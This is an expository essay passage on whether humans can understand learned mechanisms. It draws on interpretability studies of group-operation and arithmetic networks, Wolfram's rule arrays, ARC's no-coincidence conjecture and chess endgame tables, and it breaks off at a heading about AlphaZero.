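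Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment but found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. On their account, each unit tracks whether the combined reordering belongs to a particular set, called a coset, such as all the reorderings that put object 1 in position 5. The signals from the two inputs cancel out if the combined reordering is in the set, so the unit is active only if it is not. Twenty-five units that each rule out one object in one position are enough to identify the answer.

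Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Cancellation should survive if both signals change sign but fail if only one does. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they changed both signs and fell to zero when they changed one. Ordinary units turn negative totals into zero and so lose information about the cancellation. When they made the units output the absolute value of the total instead, the networks' loss fell, although the networks had never trained that way. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrices was equally consistent with cosets.

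Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real features of the individual units but had not worked out how the units fit together. The way they fit together is easiest to picture with four objects. Each object corresponds to a corner of a tetrahedron, and the matrix of a reordering moves the tetrahedron so that its corners change places in the same way. These are the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues. The reorderings that take one given corner to another form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

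Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one of the matrix families for five objects much more often than another of the same dimension. A complete version of the common family takes at least 25 units, compared with at least 100 for the rare one.

They also showed that some of the earlier tests had been too easy. They took a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, made the same changes to it as Stander and colleagues had made to theirs, and got results in the same direction. An account that passes such a test may therefore still be wrong, although one that fails is probably wrong.

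### Understanding as a short proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops a stricter test, based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. In the proof, a program reads the network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. The researcher must also prove that the program gives a valid bound for any weights. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation, a higher bound, or both.

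Gross and colleagues tried this on networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is simple: the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Averaged over 151 networks, three of their proofs compare as follows:

| Use of the explanation | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
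| Some | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Nearly all | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation greatly reduces the work a proof takes, but the proof that takes the least work loses almost 30 percentage points. The main reason is noise, the small errors left when an explanation replaces each part of the network with something simpler. In practice these errors mostly do not build up, but a proof has to assume that they build up as much as possible unless someone can explain why they do not. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of this that people could follow. If so, people could understand the main mechanism of a network yet have no short account of why the rest of it does not make the answer wrong. That would be compatible with the weak form of Explanatory Optimism and might count against the strong form.

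Wu and colleagues used the same test to compare the accounts of reordering. They trained 100 networks and tried to prove how accurate each was. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. Their proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. They inspected those networks and found that many departed from the account in identifiable ways, with some lacking units that it requires. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The matrix account left the crucial multiplication step unexplained, so they could not turn it into a useful proof either.

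A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic. Still, the dispute is partly settled, since the matrices and the cosets are two aspects of the same structure. Wu and colleagues can fully explain about half of the networks they trained, but do not claim to understand the others.

The method also helped with addition. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the units approximate products of sines and cosines, but an ordinary unit only adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. According to Wu and colleagues, Chun Hei Yip and others found in 2024 that the units together perform a kind of numerical integration, in which a sum of many small pieces approximates a smooth curve. Yip and the others used this to set limits on the network's errors.

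As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, the test favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. But it measures understanding only indirectly. A person can follow the general argument and leave the two million operations to a computer, so a compact proof confirms that an explanation is right without showing that anyone understands it.

### Addition in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how the models do it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), describes a "bag of heuristics". In the models they studied, many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer that lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder, and each makes some answers more likely. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually favour the right answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do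 Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), reports a much tidier mechanism, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines a line with several circles, and add them with a version of the Clock.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A unit that favours even answers follows a narrow heuristic, but its activity is also a wave that repeats every two numbers. The units may look like a collection of heuristics when examined one by one and like circles when examined together. Whether the circles are a real simplification depends on how much of the model's behaviour they account for. A compact proof could show this, but nobody has yet produced one for a large language model.

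More recent work suggests that there is no single answer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, for models trained from scratch on addition, the decisive factor was the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a model reads and writes. If an answer is several pieces long, the model has to work out each piece as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the answer is a single piece, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The paper also warns that two models can represent numbers similarly but use them in fundamentally different ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues instead that language models calculate digit by digit.

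*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama, a language model from Meta, handles hours, months and weekdays. The waves inside the model repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the same waves appear when it does ordinary sums. Llama apparently reuses its base-ten addition for the calendar. A researcher who expected the neatest method, a clock with 12 positions for hours and months or 7 for weekdays, would have looked for waves with the wrong periods.

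People have known how to add for thousands of years, but knowing a task well is not enough to make a network's mechanism for it easy to understand. The researchers who studied the small networks had other advantages too. Stander and colleagues found the work hard even though, as they point out, they could check every possible input, their network was small, and mathematicians had already studied the task thoroughly.

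The researchers learned something new from the networks. Nobody had described the Pizza before, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their matrix method. But both methods use mathematics that people already knew. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the waves in their network because Fourier analysis is about two hundred years old. Their work proves that people can sometimes understand a mechanism nobody designed, in a network that at first looked opaque. It is much weaker evidence about mechanisms that depend on mathematics nobody has yet developed.

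## Wolfram's rule arrays, which learn simple functions by unexplained means

The network that learned modular addition used a rule that people could write down. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created the Mathematica software, thinks this is unusual. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) built some very simple learning systems and examined what training had produced. He concluded that training typically finds a complicated computation that just happens to give the right answers. If he is right, a person could understand a target completely and still have no explanation of how a machine computes it.

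### Grids that learn

A rule array is a grid of black and white cells. The top row is the input, and each cell below it gets its colour from the nearest cells in the row above. Elementary cellular automata work the same way, except that every cell follows the same rule. In a rule array, the rule can differ from cell to cell, and each is chosen from a small set, usually of two. These choices correspond to the weights of a neural network.

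In one experiment the two rules were rule 4 and rule 146. Under rule 4, a cell is black only if, of the three cells above it, just the middle one is black. Under rule 146, a cell is black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. Wolfram put a single black cell in the top row and looked for grids in which the black pattern lasts exactly 50 steps. His program changed the rule of one random cell, ran the grid again, and kept the change unless it moved the lifetime further from 50. The program found such grids easily, and repeated runs produced quite different ones. A few were simple, but in most an intricate pattern stopped at the right step for no apparent reason.

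There is also a solution that anyone can understand, though Wolfram reports that random mutation normally misses it. If every cell follows rule 4, a single black cell copies itself down the grid forever. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white, so switching one cell in that column to rule 146 ends the pattern there. The row of that cell sets the pattern's lifetime.

### From a target function to a trained array

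Wolfram's main example is a function *f*(*x*) that jumps between 0 and 1 as *x* changes. The position of one black cell in the top row represents *x*, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row represents *f*(*x*). For instance, a black cell at the position for −1.1 should lead to a black cell at the position for 1.

The program compared the bottom row with the correct answer for every training example and added up the differences. It then changed the rule of one random cell and kept the change if the total had not increased. After 50,000 such mutations, the array closely approximated *f*. Runs with other random mutations produced different arrays that were nearly always accurate too. Wolfram could watch every cell change colour on the way from input to output, but he saw no identifiable mechanism in any of the arrays.

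He also tested the array on top rows with any number of black cells, which it had not been trained on. The most common result was an entirely white bottom row. The next most common were the rows for 0 and 1, followed by a row with both cells black. He found no simple description of which inputs lead to which result.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram explains these results by what he calls computational irreducibility. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems have to be run step by step to find out what they do, even by someone who knows their rules exactly. Other systems are reducible, meaning that there is a shortcut. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. Rule 4 is reducible when it starts from a single black cell, because every row, including the millionth, is one black cell. Nobody knows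 a comparable shortcut for rule 30, the automaton that Finzi and colleagues' language models could not learn to predict.

Wolfram believes that irreducible behaviour is common even among very simple rules, and he uses this to explain both why training succeeds and why its results are obscure. Simple rules produce such varied behaviour that some of it will fit almost any modest goal, and the variety also helps random mutation continue where it might otherwise get stuck. But when a process merely happens to fit the goal, there is no further explanation of why it fits. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

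However, Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain some aspects that a person can predict with limited effort, such as the pressure of a gas. He calls these pockets of reducibility. A science of trained systems would need pockets that involve something people want to know, and he doubts that researchers will generally find them.

### The gap between target and mechanism

Wolfram also used arrays whose cells apply one of two operations to two cells in the row above. "And" gives 1 only if both are 1, and "xor" gives 1 only if exactly one of them is. One target was rule 30 itself, which turns three bits *a*, *b* and *c* into one and has a short formula:

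*a* xor *b* xor *c* xor (*b* and *c*).

Translating the formula piece by piece gives an array that a person can follow with a diagram of the formula at hand, but this array is considerably larger than the ones that mutation finds. The smallest possible arrays for rule 30 have no structure that shows at a glance how they work or what they compute.

A simple target function reveals little about the mechanism that computes it, because many different mechanisms can compute the same function. Suppose a grid has 30 cells that each apply "and" or "xor", and it computes one bit from three. There are about 1.07 billion such grids. They can compute at most 128 different functions, because both operations give 0 when both their inputs are 0, so each function has more than eight million grids on average. Naming the function takes 7 bits, but picking out one of its grids takes another 23, and for most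 of the grids no shorter description exists. Premise 1 requires the 7 bits to describe something regular if a learner is to generalise, but it places no requirement on the other 23.

An irregular grid can still be intelligible, however. Many of its cells may have no effect on the answer, and a person who found the few that matter might be able to explain the grid from those alone.

### How much the arrays prove

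Wolfram looked for an explanation of how the arrays work and did not find one, and this is his evidence that none exists. The modular-addition network also looked unintelligible until Nanda and colleagues analysed and tested it, and Wolfram reports no comparable tests. He expects the arrays' computations to be irreducible but does not prove it. As Marr warned, failing to find a theory does not show that there isn't one.

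Some of what Wolfram saw may have been clutter. His program keeps changes that make no difference to the error, so these build up in the grid. In one run with a target lifetime of 30, it kept 780 of 1,705 mutations, although the lifetime improved only occasionally. His maps of the array for *f*(*x*) include regions where changing any single cell's rule has no effect. But clutter cannot explain everything he saw, because the smallest arrays for rule 30 have no room for it and are still hard to read.

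A successful learner is also hard to call irreducible, because working out *f*(*x*) directly is a shortcut to predicting the bottom row of the trained array. Only the pattern between the input and that row might have no shortcut. That would make the pattern hard to predict, but someone might still be able to explain why it ends in the right place.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent rather than random mutation. Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Wolfram tried a rough equivalent that always makes the single best change. On *f*(*x*) it quickly got stuck. On the lifetime problem, starting from a uniform grid, it found a slow but very "mechanical" solution, so whether a person can read the result depends partly on how the program searches. But he also trained an ordinary network with about 100 adjustable numbers on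 *f*(*x*) in the usual way, and found that equally hard to interpret.

A more serious weakness is that the arrays hardly had to generalise. The training inputs for *f*(*x*) were all the rows with a single black cell, so no ordinary input was left for testing. An array might have fitted each case separately, much as networks memorise random labels. However, the essay also includes a small transformer made of similar parts, which continued a sine wave far beyond its training data but failed on a more complicated curve. These systems are very small, and Wolfram published the work himself. The work shows that a learner can match a simple target with a mechanism that nobody has explained, but his conclusion about machine learning in general goes much further.

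Wolfram's own later experiments qualify this. In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), he used ordinary cellular automata with four colours and let mutation change the single rule that all cells share. One goal was a row of equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. The patterns were complicated early in the search, but after about 4,000 search steps one run reached a perfect solution with an almost completely simple structure. Another goal was a row with equal numbers of all four colours. Several rules achieved this at step 50 but not at the steps just before or after, and changing a single cell usually ruined the result. When Wolfram also required solutions to survive such changes, the exact solutions he found were often simple.

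He concludes that evolving a system for a simple purpose tends to produce visible patches of mechanism, and that requiring exact, robust solutions removes irreducibility. The goal of lasting exactly 50 steps was apparently too easy to have this effect, and most solutions to it still "just work" without a visible mechanism. So his earlier grids may have lacked one partly because their goals were undemanding. The modular-addition network likewise learned its rule only after long training, and under a constant pressure towards small weights that the rule arrays did not have.

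### Programs scrambled on purpose

Cryptography offers a stronger case for the gap between target and mechanism. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works. The standard modern version is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length compute the same function, one written clearly and the other a tangle, and the obfuscator scrambles one of them, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling which one it was.

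According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview of the Alignment Research Center's work on the theory of AI safety, most cryptographers believe that such obfuscators exist. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. The overview somewhat overstates what obfuscation can do when it describes the scrambled program as revealing nothing except its inputs and outputs, because Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs always reveal more.

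Suppose someone scrambles a program for addition modulo 113. A reader could try every pair of numbers, recognise addition and write a clear program that does the same, and would then understand the target completely. But if the possible original programs were all the same length, the reader could not feasibly tell from the scrambled program whether the original used the Clock, the Pizza or a table of answers.

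If obfuscators exist, even a simple function has implementations whose original organisation nobody can feasibly recover. This is a bigger problem for the strong reading of "in principle" than for the weak one, since a person with unlimited time could at least find the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Scrambling a program this way also takes deliberate effort, and nobody has shown that ordinary training does anything similar. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still takes the possibility seriously, because analysing the finished weights would be hopeless if they were obfuscated.

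### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed, by contrast, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, there ought to be some explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

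A reversible circuit *C* turns a string of 3*n* bits into another string of 3*n* bits, using gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the verifier, which receives *C* and a string π, called the advice, such that:

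- for every *C* with property *P*, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input size. One circuit with property *P* flips every bit. The property holds for an obvious reason, since an input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* ones.

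Without a reason, property *P* would be astonishing. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs has a chance of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of ending in *n* zeros as well. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

For *n* = 20, about a million outputs should end in 20 zeros, and the probability that none do is roughly 1 in 10<sup>455,000</sup>. ARC suggests building random circuits from *n*<sup>2</sup> layers of *n* gates, or 8,000 gates here. There are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> such circuits, so not even one should have property *P* by chance. Any that do presumably have some special structure, and ARC conjectures that a short string can always identify that structure to the verifier.

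The advice does not have to prove that *P* holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, it has property *P* with a probability of about 37 per cent. The verifier has to accept every circuit that has the property, so the untouched bits should be enough reason to accept this one, even though the verifier will sometimes be wrong. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, "no" answers do too. Most experts think that claim is false, as does ARC.

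Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023, and by the time of publication had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property *P* by chance. One defender of the conjecture acknowledges, in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. The evidence in its favour is slight. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with property *P* had very obvious structure. ARC also found that an earlier version, about counting triangles in networks of points, is true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible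 extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

One reader objected to the conjecture with Wolfram's argument that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. Jacob Hilton, of ARC, replied that many coincidences need no reason. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 possibilities, and about ten of them should have a feature that occurs 1 per cent of the time. A coincidence needs a reason only when it is too unlikely for the number of possibilities.

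This reply partly reconciles the two views. Among a billion 30-cell grids, millions may well compute the same simple function by chance, so Wolfram's arrays could work by coincidence without counting against ARC. But a language model that predicts far more text than its weights could store would be unlikely to arise by chance, even among the enormous number of possible weight settings, so by Hilton's standard its success should have a reason.

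### Explanations that only a machine can check

Even if the conjecture is true and something like it holds for neural networks, premise 3 does not follow, because a verifier can work through any advice its running time allows, including advice too long for a person to survey. ARC believes advice only slightly longer than the circuit would probably be enough. For a network with a trillion weights, that could still mean a trillion symbols, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

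The advice might not mean anything to a person either. The conjecture requires only that the advice make the verifier accept the right circuits, not that it describe their structure. ARC says that it is not looking for explanations humans can understand, and that it would be unsafe to assume the structures that matter for safety are understandable. Asked about networks that store a compressed table of their data, one defender of the conjecture expected the explanation to contain the same regularities as the network, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Much of an explanation of a language model could then be a list, as an explanation of memorised facts is.

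An explanation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. For a scrambled program, good advice would include the original program and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier could repeat the scrambling to check that it gives the same result, but nobody could feasibly work out this advice from the scrambled program alone. ARC hopes to avoid this problem in neural networks by monitoring training and noting each new structure as it enters the weights. In its overview, ARC admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

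## Chess endgame tables, too large to hold in mind

The explanations that would satisfy the Alignment Research Center's verifier might be far too long for anyone to read. Chess endgame tables have been that long for decades. Each table gives the correct result of every position with a particular small set of pieces. The rules of chess and a short program produce every entry, so nothing in the table is hidden, but a person could read only a tiny part of it in a lifetime.

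### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by a method called retrograde analysis. For king and rook against king, the program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces twice, once with each side to move. It then works as follows:

1. Mark as lost every position in which the side to move is in checkmate.
2. Mark as won every position with at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
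3. Mark as lost every position that has legal moves, all of them to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new marks. The unmarked positions are draws.

The round in which the program marks a position shows how many moves the win takes. With king and rook against king, the longest wins take 16 moves. A capture or a promotion changes the set of pieces, so the program needs the tables for the resulting sets first.

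Using the finished table takes no reasoning. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, every placement of the pieces has its own index number, which gives the location of its result in the file. A chess program calculates the number and reads the result.

Chess has roughly 424 trillion legal positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Looking at one per second would take more than 13 million years. In 2012, a team at Moscow State University finished tables that give the number of moves to mate for all of these positions. The tables fill about 140 terabytes. A more compact set called Syzygy, which reached seven pieces in 2018, takes about 18 terabytes. For eight pieces, people have computed only some of the tables.

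The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, by a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, if players can't claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Marc Bourzutschky has since reported a 584-move win with eight pieces. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier win of more than 200 moves and concluded that a grandmaster understood it no better than a beginner.

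Chess endgame tables are extremely regular by Kolmogorov's measure, because a program a few pages long can generate them. They are also logically deep, since nobody knows how to produce the entries from that program without an enormous amount of computation.

### An expert studies two bishops against a knight

In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a knight seemed to hold out against two bishops, and for more than a century players generally considered this ending a draw. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the endgame table for it, which showed that the bishops usually win, though they may need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate.

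Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, wanted to know whether a person could learn what such a table contains. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe the test in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's leading endgame scholar, studied the ending, and Michie's group later examined how well he played it. He could not master all of it, but they credited him with "at least partial mastery".

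This is one person's result, and he might have improved with more study or a better teacher. It also shows only how well he played, not whether he could explain why a move wins. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, cited an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chess patterns, and thought that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words.

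Michie's group then chose an ending they expected to be harder, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins from the table and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all of them asked the group to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, but busy grandmasters may have had other reasons for not answering.

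### Accurate trees that experts could not follow

Players would rather have a theory than a table. In *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, Haworth and Velliste (1998) wrote that they would like simple and usable endgame theories, "if such holy grail exists", and investigated whether neural networks could help. In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan had tried a learning program, ID3, whose results looked much easier to read. It builds decision trees, in which each answer to a question leads to another question or to a verdict.

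A person supplies the questions, such as whether Black can safely capture the pawn, and some positions with known verdicts. ID3 starts with the question whose answers leave the least uncertainty about the verdict. It sorts the positions by their answers, then does the same within each group until every position in a group has the same verdict. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a fraction *p* of the positions are won, the entropy is

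−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits per position, which is 1 when half of them are won and 0 when all or none are.

ID3 can build a tree from a small random sample of the table instead of the whole table. It then finds positions that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree. It repeats this until the tree is correct for every position.

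Quinlan used ID3 to decide whether the knight's side would lose within a few moves in endgames of rook against knight. For one version of the question, which covered 1.4 million positions, a correct decision tree had about 150 nodes, each a question or a verdict. Shapiro reports that Quinlan's machine-made rules ran five times as efficiently as the best that people had written, but chess experts could not follow them.

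A description can be short enough to read in a few minutes and still not be surveyable, because it lacks the organisation that would let a reader follow it as a whole. The 150 nodes fit on a few pages, so length was not the main difficulty. Shapiro gives an even shorter example, a table of 48 rules that Don Beal wrote in 1977. It correctly decides every position with king and pawn against king, but people who inspected it found it completely opaque.

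Shapiro blamed the obscurity of the trees on the fact that ID3 selects its examples statistically, rather than to make a point as a teacher would. The choice of tree is also fairly arbitrary. By varying the settings and the random sample, he got 128 different trees for king and pawn against king, all completely accurate but not all using the same questions.

### Dividing an ending into named parts

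Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, wanted rules that a person could understand and check mentally on any position. In his method, called structured induction, an expert divides the problem into named parts, and divides those again if necessary. ID3 then builds a small decision tree for each part, and a final tree takes the answers for the parts as its inputs.

He started with king and pawn against king, with Black to move. The expert was Tim Niblett, who already had a textbook-based strategy for this ending. One part tests whether the pawn can run, that is, whether it can safely reach the last rank without White's king having to move. A search may have to examine up to 30,000 positions to settle this, but the tree for it has 17 nodes. Another part covers pawns on the edge of the board, and others test whether White's king can get to a strong square in front of the pawn or next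 to it. The final tree is just a list of such tests. White wins if any of them is met, and otherwise the game is a draw.

The second ending was harder. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. Shapiro found no textbook that mentioned it and knew of no program that could solve it except by working out every position.

| | King and pawn v king | King and pawn v king and rook |
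|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Different combinations of answers | 2,412 | 3,196 |
| Examples needed for one undivided tree | 304 | 175 |
| Examples needed with the division | 60 | 61 |
| Trees with the division | 6 | 9 |
| Total nodes in those trees | just over 80 | 108 |
| Work, in person-weeks | about 6 | about 10 |

The second set of trees follows from the one idea that the pawn is about to become a queen, so White wins unless something delays the promotion. Its parts are the possible delays, such as White's king being in check or standing on the promotion square.

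Three people well below master strength made the first version in about four person-weeks, and it got 1,918 positions wrong, or 0.9 per cent. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied positions meant to make the rules fail. Three rounds of corrections reduced the errors to 227, 69 and finally 15. Shapiro had no complete table to check against until then, and once he had one, he removed the last 15 errors in under two hours.

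He could do this so quickly because the program prints its reasons. In one position, White has a king on g8 and the pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. The program's explanation is that Black's king controls the square where the rook can attack two pieces at once, so there is a good delay to promotion and White does not win. A player can see this on the board. If the pawn promotes on a8, the rook goes to d8, where it is protected by Black's king and attacks both White's king and the new queen, so White can't keep the queen.

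This explanation gives the highest grade of understanding because it shows why the verdict is correct and when it would change. For example, if Black's king were too far from d8, White could take the rook.

### Where the readable ideas came from

The experts had put much of this understanding into the trees, and Shapiro estimated how much. In the second ending, 129,825 of the positions are won, so the uncertainty about the verdict is 0.959 bits per position. The divided trees remove all of it. When he gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the division, 66 undivided trees removed 0.151 bits on average. He therefore attributed the other 0.808 bits, about 84 per cent, to the division. He admitted that ID3 may work less well with many questions at once, which would make this figure too high.

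Dividing up a problem can also hide its complexity instead of removing it. In the first ending, Shapiro and Niblett had the full table and kept adjusting questions to fix individual errors. The trees stayed tidy, but the questions became "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the second ending, every question had to make sense to the expert because he would have to correct it. Shapiro normally kept each question to a screenful of program code and never allowed a tree more than seven questions.

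Even a perfectly accurate set of trees can give the wrong reason for a correct answer. White was in checkmate in two of the positions in the second ending. The program correctly reported that White had not won, but it gave a delay in promoting the pawn as the reason. The experts had not looked for checkmate because it is so rare in this ending.

Later work made the division partly automatic. Stephen Muggleton, a colleague of Michie's, wrote a program called Duce that looks for ways to shorten a set of examples by introducing new concepts. It shows each proposed concept to a person, who names it or rejects it. In 1987, Muggleton reported that Duce had produced a new division of the pawn and rook ending, and that the chess expert Ivan Bratko found its concepts meaningful. Here compression did lead to concepts a person could use, although a person had to approve each one, and Shapiro's group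 had devised the questions that the examples answered.

### A network that plays without calculating

Endgame tables are not learned, so they show only that something regular can be too large to hold in mind. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a learner that has to play the whole game. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion.

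This network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest chance, whereas chess programs usually examine many possible continuations first. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there, but its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower.

The network can't have done this by storing the estimates. If it holds about as much information per parameter as the language models that Morris and colleagues measured, it has room for about a sixteenth of a bit per estimate. It must have found regularities, as premise 1 requires, but the result is still long by human standards, since reading its parameters at one per second would take eight and a half years.

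Unlike a table with distances to mate, the network also did not reliably learn how to win the positions it recognized as won. When several moves all gave it an almost certain win, it could wander between winning positions without ever finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases.

Researchers have found some familiar ideas inside networks of this kind. Adam Karvonen trained a language model only on lists of chess moves, and reported in 2024 that he could read the position on the board from the model's internal activity with about 99 per cent accuracy.

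In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. Using puzzles in which the best move depends on what happens later, they replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly different position. This often did unusual damage when the square was the destination of the player's move after next. A simple readout of the network's activity could also predict that move with 92 per cent accuracy. Diogo Cruz (2025) found traces of moves up to seven ahead, but how far ahead these reached depended strongly on the position.

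Every chess player understands looking ahead, so part of the mechanism is intelligible. But these experiments used positions chosen because looking ahead matters in them, so they do not explain how the network judges a quiet position or why it prefers one move there to another.

### Knowing why a move wins

An optimist can reply that people already understand endgame tables completely, because they understand the program that makes them. They do understand the table as a whole, since anyone who follows the four steps can say why every verdict must be correct. But for a particular move, the program explains only that the move wins because every reply leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. That is true of every winning move in every ending, so it does not help a player see what this move achieves or predict whether it would still win if one piece stood elsewhere.

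Even with enough paper, a person could not check every verdict by hand. One line of play is easy to check, but it proves little, because the opponent might have had a better defence. A complete check has to cover every defence. If a win takes ten moves and the opponent has five possible replies each time, there are nearly two million lines. At one minute per line, checking them would take almost four years without a break. Many lines reach the same positions, which reduces the work, but checking a win in 549 moves would still be hopeless.

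In practice people trust the computer, and they can know from a table that a move wins without knowing why. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko discussed a similar case, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem about maps, which used a computer calculation that nobody could read through. He argued that mathematicians normally expect a proof to be surveyable, and that accepting this one meant relying on something like experimental evidence. Endgame tables need the same kind of evidence. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of no way to validate a table except to compare it with another one built from scratch. When they moved their own systems to a new computer, they found discrepancies that took five months to resolve.

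The optimist's best reply is that a short approximation may be enough. When Shapiro dropped two questions about rare cases from the tree for running pawns, it shrank from 17 nodes to 13 and was still right in 99.998 per cent of cases. A player who learns such a rule understands why nearly all of these pawns get through, and can treat the rest as exceptions.

How useful an approximation is depends on the task. A player with a 99 per cent chance of keeping the win at each move will usually complete a win that takes ten moves, but will complete one that takes 549 moves only about once in 250 attempts. In the longest wins, exceptions to the approximation may make up most of what there is to know. Even in rook against bishop, strong chess programs without tables still miss some of the wins.

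All the successful explanations depended on dividing an ending into parts, and Shapiro's first ending shows how this can fail. In some positions, Black's king can stop the pawn from running, or it can stop White's king from reaching its strong square, but no single move does both. Neither threat works when considered separately, so the trees would have classified these positions as draws, although White wins. Shapiro added a sixth question to identify them.

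One extra question was enough with three pieces on the board. More pieces allow more threats to combine, and people can consider only about four interacting variables at once. If nearly all the threats in an ending affected one another, the list of special cases could become as unmanageable as the table. The rules of chess don't guarantee that every ending divides into parts a person could name, and nobody seems to have found such parts for the win in 549 moves. Such parts may not exist, or perhaps nobody has studied that ending as patiently as Shapiro's group studied the ending with one pawn and a rook.

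## AlphaZero's chess concepts, taught to grandmasters

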